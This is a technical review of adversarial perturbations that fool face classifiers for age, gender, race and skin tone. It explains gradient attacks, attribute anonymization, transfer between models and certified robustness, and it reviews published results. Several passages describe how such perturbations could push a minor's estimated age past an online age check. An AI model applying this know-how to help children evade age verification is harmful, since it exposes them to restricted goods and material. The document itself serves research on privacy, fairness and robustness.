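# Adversarial perturbations that fool age, gender and skin tone classifiers on photographs

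## What demographic classifiers do and what it takes to fool them

A demographic classifier is a model that predicts a person's apparent age, gender, race or skin tone from an image. An apparent attribute is what an observer or model infers from the image, which may differ from the person's true age or how they identify. Online services use these classifiers to keep children away from restricted goods and material, and researchers use them to count how many people from each group appear in large collections of photographs.

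An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed to make a model err. On a portrait, it can change the model's answer from "female" to "male", or add years to an estimated age, while a person notices little or nothing. *Facial Age Estimation* (Guest, Lievens and colleagues, 2025) lists such perturbations among the unsolved problems of using age estimation in practice, along with poor lighting, make-up and demographic bias.

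### From photograph to label

A face detector first draws a box around the face. Software then crops the photograph to that box, often rotates it so that the eyes are level, and scales it to a fixed size. A neural network turns the cropped pixels into a list of scores, one per class, and a final step converts these into probabilities that add up to one. Gender classifiers usually have two classes and predict the one with the higher probability. Race classifiers work the same way with more classes.

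Age is a little different because the answer has to be a number. Some networks output an age in years. Others output a probability for each age class, and *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) converts these to years by multiplying each class's age by its probability and adding the results. An age check then lets the person through if the estimate reaches a threshold, which was 13 years in the paper's tests.

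Suppose a network gives a child's face a probability of 0.6 for the age band 3–9, 0.3 for 10–19 and 0.1 for 20–29. Averaging the midpoints of the bands, weighted by these probabilities, gives an estimate of 10.4 years, and the child fails the age check. Moving 0.15 of probability from the youngest band to the oldest raises the estimate to 13.2, and the child passes, even though 3–9 is still the most probable band.

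FairFace, one of two research tools that recur in this literature, is both a dataset and a network. For *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) collected 108,501 faces, mostly from Flickr, because existing public collections were largely of white faces. They then trained a ResNet-34, a standard image network with 34 layers, on them. The network returns a gender, one of nine age bands and one of seven race groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Most commercial vendors had already withdrawn their race classifiers by then, which may be one reason so many studies of race labels rely on this network.

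DeepFace is a free Python package. One function call detects the face, aligns it, pads it with black so that resizing does not distort it, and passes it to separate models for age, gender and race. The developers built all three models by retraining VGG-Face, a face recognition network.

A vision-language model, which takes an image and a text prompt and answers in free text, can do the same job without special training. Sarridis and colleagues asked two such models how old the person appeared to be and told them to reply with a single integer.

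### Skin tone, and what "correct" means

Two skin tone scales are in common use. The Fitzpatrick scale began as a medical description of how skin responds to ultraviolet light. Its six types run from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. According to *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023), the first version had four types and covered only white skin; the types for brown and dark skin came later. The Monk scale describes visible colour in ten steps. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues preferred it for *FACET*, Meta's fairness benchmark of 32,000 images, because the Fitzpatrick types distinguish poorly among dark tones.

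Some software calculates skin tone with a formula instead of a network. The usual one is the individual typology angle,

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180°/π,

where L* is the lightness of the skin pixels and b* their position between blue and yellow. It leaves out the axis from green to red altogether. It also inherits whatever the lamp and the camera did to the colours, a problem for every method that works from photographs. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, note that a person at step 10 of the Monk scale can look like step 3 under intense light.

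All of these classifiers learn from labels, and for most attributes the labels are other people's impressions. For FairFace, three crowd workers judged the race, gender and age group of each face, and an answer became the label if at least two of them agreed on it. If all three differed, three more workers judged the image, and Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded it if those workers did not agree either. They then trained a model on the initial labels and manually rechecked the faces where the model and the workers differed. Gustafson and colleagues had annotators record "perceived gender presentation" rather than gender, on the grounds that nobody can determine gender from an image alone. For skin tone, three annotators each picked at least two neighbouring steps on the Monk scale, so the label is a spread of values.

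"Correct", for gender, race and skin tone, therefore means agreement with an annotator. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives this caveat for its own race accuracy figures, which rely on FairFace labels. Such labels are more reliable for some categories than for others. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), Wei, Gulati and colleagues had 19 people sort faces by race. The raters recognised White, Black and Asian faces 89% to 97% of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. On the Monk scale, annotators compared by Matias and colleagues chose the same step for only 38.8% of people, though they came within one step for 88%.

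Age can be checked against a date of birth, but not every dataset records a person's actual age. UTKFace, another common collection of faces, lists an age in years for each picture. The age bands in FairFace are crowd workers' guesses, so an "age error" against FairFace is an error about how old someone looks.

Fooling a classifier does not always make its output wrong. If a perturbation raises the age estimate for a 15-year-old from 15 to 19, the new estimate is false. If it changes "male" to "female", the output differs from the annotators' label, but it may be correct, for example when they labelled a transgender woman male.

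### Perturbation, budget, transfer

Write the image as a long list of numbers x, three per pixel for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. A perturbation δ is a second list of the same length, and the altered image is x + δ. The budget, ε, is the most that any one value may change. Researchers usually write it as a fraction of the full range: with ε = 8/255, a red value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. (Some methods limit the change in other ways, for instance by a similarity score between the two pictures.)

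Such small steps can suffice because there are so many of them. A colour crop of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, holds 150,528 values. If the classifier's score were a plain weighted sum of those values, raising each value with a positive weight by ε and lowering each value with a negative weight by ε would raise the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. These shifts all move the score in the same direction, whereas the effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. Real networks are not weighted sums, but they behave roughly like one over small changes, with weights given by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel value. A formula that averages the colour of the cheeks is much harder to shift this way, because changing each value by at most ε changes the average by at most ε.

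Computing the gradient requires full access, or white-box access, which means that the maker of the perturbation can read the model's weights and compute gradients through it. Anyone can have this for FairFace or DeepFace, whose weights are public, but a teenager facing a commercial age check does not. The maker can instead compute the perturbation against a source model, which they control, and hope that the error carries over to an unseen model, to which they have no access. The perturbation transfers if it causes the intended error on the unseen model. An age estimate that drops when the maker wanted it to rise does not count, because it doesn't help someone who needs to look 18.

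There are two ways to produce δ. One is to optimise it for a single image, with repeated passes through the source model until the output changes. This tailors δ closely to that image, but the process must be repeated for each new one. The other is to train a generator, a network that learns from many images how to perturb any image in a single pass. Training takes a lot of computation, but perturbing each photograph afterwards takes very little and doesn't require the source model, so a generator could run inside a camera app.

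The perturbation also has to survive preprocessing. A real system detects, rotates, crops and rescales the face before classifying it, which mixes neighbouring pixels. An experiment that perturbs the finished crop doesn't test whether the perturbation survives these steps. Defenders can also try to remove the perturbation by processing the picture further, for example by compressing it, which is called purification.

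### Four purposes, one technique

Much of the work on faces aims to protect privacy. Someone who posts a portrait may be happy for friends to recognise them but not want a data broker to infer their age or gender from it. The perturbation must then make the demographic classifier err, and often must do so without disrupting a face matcher, software that decides whether two face images show the same person.

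Evasion uses the same error to get past a check. A 15-year-old who wants an account for adults needs the estimated age to rise above the cutoff, and does not care what else changes.

A third set of studies attacks systems that balance demographic groups in their results. For example, an image search engine may run a gender classifier on its results and reorder them to show equal shares of men and women. If enough of the photographs are perturbed, the engine balances the results using wrong labels, so users can see more of one gender even when the engine counts equal shares of both.

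Perturbations can also make a model's decisions fairer. A model that predicts something unrelated to gender, such as whether a person is smiling, may still rely on gender. Adding a perturbation to the inputs can reduce this reliance without retraining the model, by making group membership harder to extract.

All four require finding a δ within some limit that moves a chosen output of a chosen model. They differ in which output must move, in which direction, and what must stay the same. Progress on one is therefore largely progress on the others. For example, a generator that reliably hides gender from unseen classifiers would protect a person who posts a portrait, and would also corrupt a search engine's count of women.

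### How often classifiers err with nobody's help

Demographic classifiers make errors even on unperturbed photographs, and they make more on some groups than on others. In the classic audit, MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. All three did worst on women with darker skin, with error rates between 20.8% and 34.7%. On men with lighter skin, Microsoft's classifier made no errors and IBM's had an error rate of 0.3%. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites a 2019 audit in which commercial services did consistently worse on transgender people and had no label for non-binary people.

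Those figures are out of date. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that the vendors named in the 2018 audit have since updated their systems and substantially reduced the gaps, most of all for darker-skinned women. There appears to be no re-test of the same services from 2025 or 2026, so their current error rates are unclear.

Wei and colleagues tested the research tool FairFace in 2026 on photographs with known labels. It was correct 97% of the time for gender, 90% for race and 73% for age group, and its age mistakes fell in neighbouring groups. Accuracy was lower on photographs from the wild. In Kärkkäinen and Joo's own 2019 tests on pictures from Twitter, news outlets and protests, it was 95.7% for gender and 81.5% for race, and only about a quarter of Latino faces received the label that annotators had given them. Gender accuracy ranged from 87.3% for East Asian men to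 99.1% for Middle Eastern men.

DeepFace looks weaker than FairFace. Its documentation gives 97.44% accuracy for gender and an average age error of 4.65 years. But on generated images whose prompts specified race and gender, *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) measured DeepFace's accuracy at 93% for gender and 88% for race, against over 99% and about 95% for FairFace. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found that DeepFace agreed with a human reviewer on 48 of 50 generated images, though this is a small sample. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) ran both tools on the same 79,902 faces from a web-scraped dataset. The share classified as men was 57% to 61% with FairFace and above 70% with DeepFace, so the two must disagree about the gender of at least roughly one face in ten, even on unperturbed images.

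General-purpose models are uneven in a different way. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested four models that accept images, sound and text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, since superseded, got gender right for about 97% of faces, and its age estimate was within five years of the recorded age for 54% of people in one dataset and 63% in the other. It scored 90% and 88% on Fitzpatrick skin type, with answers one type off counted as correct. Three smaller open models scored between 0% and 15% on type VI, the darkest. One of them, Qwen 2.5 Omni, answered "type III" for nearly every face. Under the same scoring rule, it got 100% on types II, III and IV, close to 0% on the rest, and about 50% overall. Elobaid did not split the gender results by skin tone, so they don't show whether the gap that Buolamwini and Gebru measured has closed in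 general-purpose models.

Dedicated skin tone classifiers do better, though the labels limit their accuracy. The best 10-step model that Matias and colleagues tested, their own SkinToneNet, picked the exact Monk step for 43% of images and came within one step for 87%, about as close as their human annotators came to each other. On Casual Conversations v2, a video dataset not used in its training, the figures fell to 26% and 71%. Random guessing would give 10% and 28%. They also found that earlier near-perfect scores were due in large part to testing on pictures of people who also appeared in the training set, which meant a network could memorise the person without learning the tone.

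Age estimates on young faces are typically off by several years. Sarridis and colleagues tested seven models and measured mean errors, averaged over three datasets, of 3.4 years for the FairFace model, 5.1 for MiVOLO, a specialised age and gender model, and 9.0 for the worst model. Errors of that size can put a child on the wrong side of a threshold at 13 even when the photograph is unaltered. MiVOLO classified 22.7% of the children aged 3–9 in the FairFace dataset as 13 or older.

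It would be careless to count those children as successful attacks. Sarridis and colleagues avoid this by using a flip rate, which takes only the underage faces that a model classified correctly before the change and measures the share it classifies as of age afterwards.

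## Experiments with full access to the classifier

The easiest way to see how little each pixel value must change to alter a label is to put numbers into the weighted sum described earlier.

### The arithmetic of many small changes

Suppose a gender classifier takes a colour crop of 224 by 224 pixels, scales its 150,528 values to between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, and adds up the results. It labels the photograph "female" if the total is above zero and "male" if it is below. One photograph scores +1.0, and an attacker may change each value by at most 2/255, or about 0.0078.

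Now lower every value that has a positive weight by 2/255, and raise every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. The score falls by

150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.18,

which takes it from +1.0 to −0.18, and the label changes to "male". With random signs, the typical shift is only

√150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.003.

Each value moves equally far in both cases, but choosing the signs makes the effect nearly 400 times larger. (The sum ignores values already at 0 or 1, which can move only one way.)

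Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks are vulnerable for this same reason, that they are "too linear". This can't be literally right, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption and found that an image and its perturbed version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network bends more along the gradient sign direction than along a random one. The calculation is therefore a poor guide to exactly how far a real network's score will move.

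### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method, from the same 2014 paper, applies the calculation to a network in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

Here J is the loss, a measure of how badly the model's output fits the label y, and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the pixel values. For a gender label, J is usually −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gives to y. Raising the loss lowers that probability, and once it drops below one half, the model predicts the other label.

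An age in years needs more care. The obvious loss is the squared error, (f(x) − y)², where f(x) is the estimated age and y the true one. Its gradient is 2(f(x) − y)∇ₓf(x), so its direction depends on the mistake the model already makes. If the model takes a 15-year-old for 14, raising the loss makes the estimate lower still. And if y is the model's own estimate, the gradient is zero and nothing moves. It is simpler to drop the loss and push the estimate itself:

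x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓf(x)) to look older, with a minus sign to look younger.

An age estimate given as a number has no label to flip, so the experimenter has to decide how large a change counts as a successful attack. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025), which attacked an age network on 1,200 photographs, set the threshold at four years above or below the original estimate.

Because the gradient changes as the picture changes, one large step often misses. Projected gradient descent takes many small ones and recomputes the gradient each time:

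xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))).

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π clips each value to within ε of the original and to the valid range. When the output is an age in years, f again replaces J. Many versions run the attack from several random starting points within the budget. Madry and colleagues introduced the method, and according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) it has become the standard attack for testing defences.

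Mithila (2026), whose master's thesis is called *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models*, trained a 50-layer ResNet to sort UTKFace photographs into five race groups. It classified 81.5% of 4,741 test images correctly, compared with 43% for always answering "White". One gradient sign step cut the model's accuracy to 17.1%, and ten steps of projected gradient descent cut it to 2.0%.

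The budget was 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale (about 25/255), roughly thirteen times the budget in the calculation above, although Mithila calls these perturbations minimal. Perturbations of about that size can also change what people see, and if a person sees an older face too, it is hard to say that the classifier has been fooled. *Simultaneous Adversarial Training* (2018) perturbed faces from Adience, a dataset labelled by age group, and found that some also looked older or younger to a human. Its examples include one at 32/256 and one at 64/256.

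### Forty attributes, forty networks

The first detailed study of adversarial perturbations on facial attributes looked for the smallest change that would fool a classifier, with no fixed limit on its size. In *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016) trained 40 networks, one for each yes-or-no label in CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The labels include Male, Young, Big Nose and Wearing Necklace. Each network had 16 layers and was trained to output a number close to +1 if the attribute was present and −1 if it was absent, with zero as the cutoff. On average, the networks got 9.2% of test labels wrong, compared with 12.7% for the previous best system and about 20% for always giving the more common answer.

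Their method, the fast flipping attribute algorithm (FFA), works like this:

1. Run the photograph through the network and read off the score.
2. Invert the score and propagate it back through the network to the pixels. This gives a direction that pushes the score towards zero. It requires no true label, only the network's own output.
3. Move the picture along that direction, doubling the step each time, until the answer flips.
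4. Search between the last two positions, halving the gap each time, for the smallest change that still flips the answer. Round the pixel values to whole numbers from 0 to 255.

Unlike the gradient sign method, FFA uses the gradient itself, so it makes the largest changes to the values that most affect the score. A flip counted only if the altered picture scored at least 0.95 on a similarity measure that aligns it with the original and compares their structure.

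Rozsa and colleagues tried this on 1,000 photographs, with 40,000 labels in total. FFA flipped 13,268 of the labels that the networks had right. The same search along the gradient sign direction flipped 8,345. *Facial Attributes* (Rozsa, Günther and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the study, gives these as 36.6% and 23.0% of all the correct labels.

Success rates varied greatly between attributes, which the averages don't show. The perturbations flipped the classification of most photographs for Young and Big Nose, but of none for Wavy Hair, Wearing Necklace, Wearing Earrings and Wearing Hat. In 2016 this seemed to be a new finding, since no network tested until then had resisted such perturbations without special training.

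The follow-up partly undercuts that reading. When Rozsa and colleagues recomputed the gradient after each small step, the share of correct labels that FFA flipped rose from 37% to 60%. On a single network trained on all 40 labels at once, which was slightly more accurate, the share reached 74%, and almost every attribute could be flipped. The original networks also used an unusual training loss. On networks trained with softmax loss, the usual choice for classifiers, 78% of correct labels flipped. Some attributes on the original 40 networks still did not flip, but failing to find a perturbation doesn't prove that none exists.

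### Photographs that are already on the wrong side

Rozsa and colleagues then tested whether an imperceptible change could correct a network's mistakes. It could for nearly 73% of the misclassified training images. In one example, the gender network labels a photograph of a man female until a perturbation, invisible unless magnified, changes the label to male. They call such pictures "natural adversarial" images, meaning ordinary photographs that already behave as if someone had perturbed them.

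These images came from the training set, so the networks had already been trained on their correct labels. More training helped surprisingly little. FFA could correct 2,918 wrong labels after two passes through the data and 2,753 when training had finished, and 1,639 photograph-and-label pairs appeared in both counts. The networks also became only slightly harder to fool, as the number of correct labels that FFA could flip fell from 13,621 to 13,268.

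Low confidence may explain the 73%. When a network misclassifies a training image, its score is often close to zero, so a small perturbation is enough to flip the label. This would also explain why FFA flipped wrong labels twice as often as right ones. Flip rates that count only labels the model had right, such as the one Sarridis and colleagues use, leave out these corrections.

### Changing some labels and keeping others

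A perturbation aimed at one attribute can disturb others. Rozsa and colleagues found that, on the network that predicted all 40 labels together, flipping the Young label also flipped the Attractive label more than half the time. Such side effects are a problem for a portrait that should hide its owner's gender but stay otherwise usable.

Chhabra, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Anonymizing k-Facial Attributes via Adversarial Perturbations*, wrote the choice of attributes into the loss. Each attribute gets a target class j and contributes the term

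max{−c, (highest probability among the other classes) − P(j)}.

The target is a different class from the current one if the attribute is to be hidden, and the current class if it is to be kept. Suppose the classifier gives "male" 0.9 and "female" 0.1, and the target is "female". The term starts at 0.8 and falls as the picture changes. With c = 0.1 it stops falling once "female" leads by 0.55 to 0.45, so distorting the picture further for that label would not lower the term. The full loss is the sum of these terms and the squared difference between the two images, and the software minimises it over 10,000 steps.

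A perturbation can move three scores while holding two others fixed because this sets only five conditions on a photograph with tens of thousands of values.

Chhabra and colleagues ran the method with full access to an attribute classifier built from VGG-Face, on the 19,962 test images of CelebA. When they targeted three attributes together, accuracy collapsed for all of them:

| Label in the dataset | Correct before | Correct after |
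|---|---|---|
| Male | 87.7% | 3.9% |
| Not male | 80.4% | 0% |
| Smiling | 64.6% | 0.02% |
| Not smiling | 75.3% | 0.1% |
| Attractive | 89.3% | 0.3% |
| Not attractive | 71.6% | 0.4% |

In a second test, they flipped the same three attributes while keeping Heavy Makeup and High Cheekbones. The classifier's scores for the first three reversed, and the other two stayed roughly the same. On MUCT, a smaller set of 3,706 webcam images, the classifier got the gender wrong for every altered image. An earlier method, which blended each face with another person's, had left 276 of 1,779 men and 566 of 1,821 women correctly labelled, and it distorted the pictures more.

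To preserve identity as well, Chhabra and colleagues added a term that keeps the output of a face matcher, OpenFace, close to its original value. Matching accuracy barely changed with OpenFace or with VGG-Face, which they had left out of that term. The gender results are less informative about privacy in practice, because the classifier that failed was the one they had optimised against. A data broker's classifier would fail too only if the perturbations transfer to it.

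### A profile picture that aged

A programmer who blogs as zhuowei used full access to a classifier to perturb a picture for a public service. The classifier, m3inference, is a tool from university researchers that predicts a Twitter user's age group and gender, and whether the account belongs to an organisation, from the username, display name, biography and profile picture. The researchers published its code and weights, and a website let anyone try it. zhuowei made a perturbed profile picture that looks the same as the original and uploaded it to Twitter. The tool's predicted age group changed from 19–29, with a probability of 47.8%, to 40 or over, with a probability of 64.5%.

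The gradient sign method had raised the probability of "40 or over" only to about 30%, but L-BFGS, a slower optimiser, succeeded. The programmer set a target above 90%, expecting Twitter's JPEG compression to erase part of the perturbation. Compression during the upload lowered the probability from 90% to 64.5%. The attack took 78 lines of code, a day of work, and 20 minutes of computing on a laptop without a graphics card.

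The case shows that a perturbation can survive an upload and still work on a live service, provided that the service runs a model whose weights are public. It is weak evidence about faces, because the picture showed a rocket launch, the tool's first guess was shaky, and adding a "1" to the username had already changed its age prediction.

In *An Adversarial Perturbation Approach Against CNN-based Soft Biometrics Detection*, Marrone and Sansone (2019) aimed to apply adversarial perturbations in the physical world, using printed stickers that hide a person's ethnicity from a classifier. This is a different problem from altering a photograph, since other people can see a sticker.

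### Whose labels flip most easily

Two groups can get equally accurate labels and still differ in how easily those labels flip. Imagine a classifier that is right about everyone, but places 70% of one group within reach of a given perturbation and only 30% of another. An ordinary accuracy audit would find nothing wrong. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call this robustness bias. For each group they calculated

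I(τ) = (images classified correctly and more than τ from the decision boundary) / (all images in the group),

and compared the area under this curve with the area for everyone else. The distance to the boundary is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network, so they bracketed it. Two attacks that search for small perturbations, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, gave upper bounds. Randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over many noisy copies of an image, gave lower ones.

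In all six networks trained to sort UTKFace photographs into five age groups, the age labels of Black people and of people aged 40–60 were easier to flip than average, and those of Asian people and of children up to 15 were harder. For the 15–25 and over-60 groups, the direction depended on the network. Gender made hardly any difference on Adience. Across all the datasets, the same groups were weaker under both attacks in 94% of comparisons, so the pattern depends little on the choice of attack.

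The comparison between groups may mislead for two reasons. First, the curve counts only correctly classified images but divides by the whole group, so a group for which the network is less accurate scores lower even if its distances are the same. With accuracies of only 66% to 71% on UTKFace, this effect could be large. Second, the comparison covers one attribute at a time. If the Asian faces in the dataset include more children, the results for "Asian" and "up to 15" could be partly the same finding.

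Later work doesn't settle the matter. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) found that training a classifier to treat groups more equally can make it easier to fool, because images end up closer to the decision boundary. *Adversarial Robustness of VAEs across Intersectional Subgroups* (2024) found less robustness for women and older people than for men and younger people, but it tested networks that compress and rebuild images rather than label them. Mithila planned to compare race groups under attack but reported only overall accuracy.

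The most recent comparison by group comes from *FIDA* (2026), which tampers with the network itself so that a trigger in the image produces a chosen race label. The attack succeeded on 99.1% to 99.7% of images in each of four groups. Success rates this close to 100% can't show whether the groups are equally robust. No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to perturb individual photographs and compare groups on a current age or gender model.

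### A guarantee for one modern age model

An attack shows that some perturbation works. A certificate puts a limit on what any perturbation could do. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, produced one for MiVOLO-v2, the successor to the age and gender model that Sarridis and colleagues tested. They added random noise to a photograph thousands of times and averaged the age estimates. The average changes more smoothly than any single estimate, and its smoothness yields a radius within which it cannot move by more than T years. In the simplest version of their result the radius is

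R = σ√ln(1 + T²/C),

where σ is the strength of the noise and C is the variance of the estimates across the noisy copies. With σ = 0.75 and T = 6 years, estimates that typically vary by 6 years give a radius of 0.62. If they vary by only 2 years, the radius is 1.14.

A sharper version, which also uses the gradient and the known range of ages, gave a mean radius of 2.15 on 100 UTKFace photographs at 64 by 64 pixels. The radius is a Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. A change of length 2.15, spread evenly over the 12,288 values of such an image, alters each value by just under 5/255. For a typical photograph in the test, a perturbation that changes each value by at most about 4/255 should therefore not move the averaged estimate by more than six years. This guarantee holds with 90% confidence.

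The guarantee is real but of limited use for an age check. A six-year shift in the estimate is enough to put a 13-year-old over a threshold of 18. Noise of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 also obscures most of the picture. The formula gives a larger radius when a model's estimate hardly varies, whether or not the estimate is right, so a model that answered "35" for everyone would have an unlimited radius. The guarantee covers only the averaged model, which needs thousands of runs per photograph, and not MiVOLO-v2 as normally used. There seems to be no published gradient attack on the ordinary version, so the smallest change that would push a child's estimated age over a threshold is unknown.

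## Why an error on one model can appear on another

Almost every experiment so far tested a perturbation on the same model that supplied its gradient. Whether the perturbation also fools an unseen model depends on what the two models have in common, and the weighted-sum classifier from earlier gives an idea of how much they need to share.

Give an unseen model the same 150,528 inputs and weights of +0.001 or −0.001, but with its own pattern of signs. The perturbation moves each value by ε in the direction that suits the source model. This also works on the unseen model wherever the two weights have the same sign, and backfires wherever they differ. If the signs agree on a share q of the values, the unseen model's score moves by

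(2q − 1) × 150,528 × 0.001 × ε.

When the two models' weights are unrelated, their signs agree on about half of the values (q ≈ 1/2), and the perturbation has no more effect than random noise. Lowering a score from +1.0 to zero requires the signs to agree on 92% of the values when ε = 2/255, but only 61% when ε = 8/255.

An error can appear on both models even if they aren't near copies, provided that the perturbation budget is large enough. Why this happens is an open question. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists several proposed explanations that overlap a good deal, including similar gradients, similar decision boundaries and shared features.

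### Faint patterns in the training data

The best-known answer is that models trained on similar data learn the same weakly visible patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for every image:

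E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

For gender, jaw width might be a robust feature, while a faint skin texture left by make-up or a camera's smoothing filter might be useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns both kinds of feature. A second network trained on similar photographs will probably learn many of the same faint textures, so a perturbation that reverses them will mislead both networks.

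Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such patterns are real on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object. They perturbed each training picture until a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the pictures look wrongly labelled, such as dogs marked "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they gave all pictures of one class the same wrong label, with a different label for each class, so a network that relied on the visible content would get the test pictures wrong. The network still got 43.7% right. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of those classes.

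Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on relabelled pictures made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these pictures, as the explanation predicts. But five architectures are few, and a generally capable architecture might score high on both measures. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that other kinds of perturbation exist. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built perturbations designed not to transfer and found that a network could not learn a good classifier from them.

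*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that changes to the pixels transferred between image classifiers, while changes made directly to a network's internal values showed little or no transfer. The classifiers all take pixels as input, but each represents them differently internally. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes that perturbations transfer because networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which makes the features overlap, and correlations in the data lead different networks to similar overlaps. When the experimenters removed the overlap, 1,000 attempts produced no successful perturbation at any size limit they tried.

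Adversarial training, in which a model learns from perturbed images with their correct labels, is another test. It discourages reliance on the fragile patterns, so perturbations from standard models should have little effect on a model hardened this way, and *RobustBlack* cites results that support this. Hardened models still seem to share weaknesses with one another. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that perturbations transferred among such models, even across architectures, but only weakly to models outside the group. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), perturbations made on hardened models transferred better than those made on standard ones. A company that hardens its age classifier therefore gains less protection if attackers can obtain another hardened model.

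If this explanation is right, perturbations should transfer more readily between demographic classifiers trained on similar data. Two gender classifiers trained on CelebA should learn the same faint patterns that separate its male and female celebrities. A vendor's model trained on private identity photographs may not have learned those patterns.

### Boundaries that lie close together

Geometrically, a perturbation transfers when it moves an image past the decision boundaries of both networks. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how far an image must move before each of two networks changes its answer. On handwritten digits, the average distance to the source network's boundary, in the direction of the perturbation, was 1.64. The two boundaries were only 0.32 apart in that direction, so a perturbation of length 5 goes well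 past both. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63, which was still too small to prevent transfer.

Transfer often works in only one direction. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) discusses this as an objection to this account, since similarity is mutual, but two boundaries that are close to each other can still produce one-way transfer. Suppose model A changes its answer after a shift of 1 and model B after a shift of 2. A perturbation just large enough to fool B also fools A, but one just large enough to fool A doesn't fool B. A more serious limitation is that this account predicts when a perturbation will transfer but doesn't explain why the boundaries are close. Shared faint patterns could be the reason, so the two explanations are compatible.

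Tramèr and colleagues also made a perturbation without using any model. To fool models that tell 3s from 7s, they took the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 and used it to shift each image a distance of 4 towards the other digit. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a simple neural network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image. Some of the pictures showed a faint trace of the other digit. For gender, the same method would use the difference between the average male and the average female portrait.

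Transfer is not guaranteed even when both models are accurate and easy to fool. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by giving two central pixels values with opposite signs in every image of a 3 and the same sign in every image of a 7. A linear model can't use this pattern, but the quadratic model learned to rely on it. Small perturbations could still fool each model, but those that fooled one did not fool the other.

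The fast flipping attribute algorithm leaves the picture just past the source model's boundary, and the loss that Chhabra and colleagues used stops pushing it further at a set margin, so both should do worse on an unseen model than a method that uses its whole perturbation budget.

### Several source models at once

If part of a perturbation exploits quirks of one source model, computing it against several models should reduce that part. Suppose each model's gradient consists of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 3, and that the private parts point in unrelated directions. Averaging the gradients of K models leaves the shared part at 1 and shrinks the private part to 3/√K. The fraction of a fixed-length step that goes in the shared direction is then

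1 / √(1 + 9/K),

or 0.32 with one source model and 0.55 with four.

Building an attack on several source models instead of one can make it transfer much more often. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared over a hundred attacks on 1,000 images with ε = 16/255. The test models included four vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and compare the patches with one another. A standard attack that carries momentum from step to step fooled these four on an average of 22.8% of images when built on a ResNet-50 alone, and 54.4% when built on four convolutional models.

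An attacker who wants to fool an age check can download several public models, but the calculation assumes that the models' quirks are unrelated. DeepFace's three models all come from VGG-Face, and quirks inherited from it would not cancel. Adding a second DeepFace model should therefore help less than adding a model with a different backbone (the network on which a classifier is built).

### Generators against per-image methods

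A generator has to find perturbations that work on many images, so it can't rely on a quirk of the source model's gradient at a single photograph. This should help the perturbations transfer to other models. But the generator also trains against the source model for a long time, so it may overfit to that model's weaknesses.

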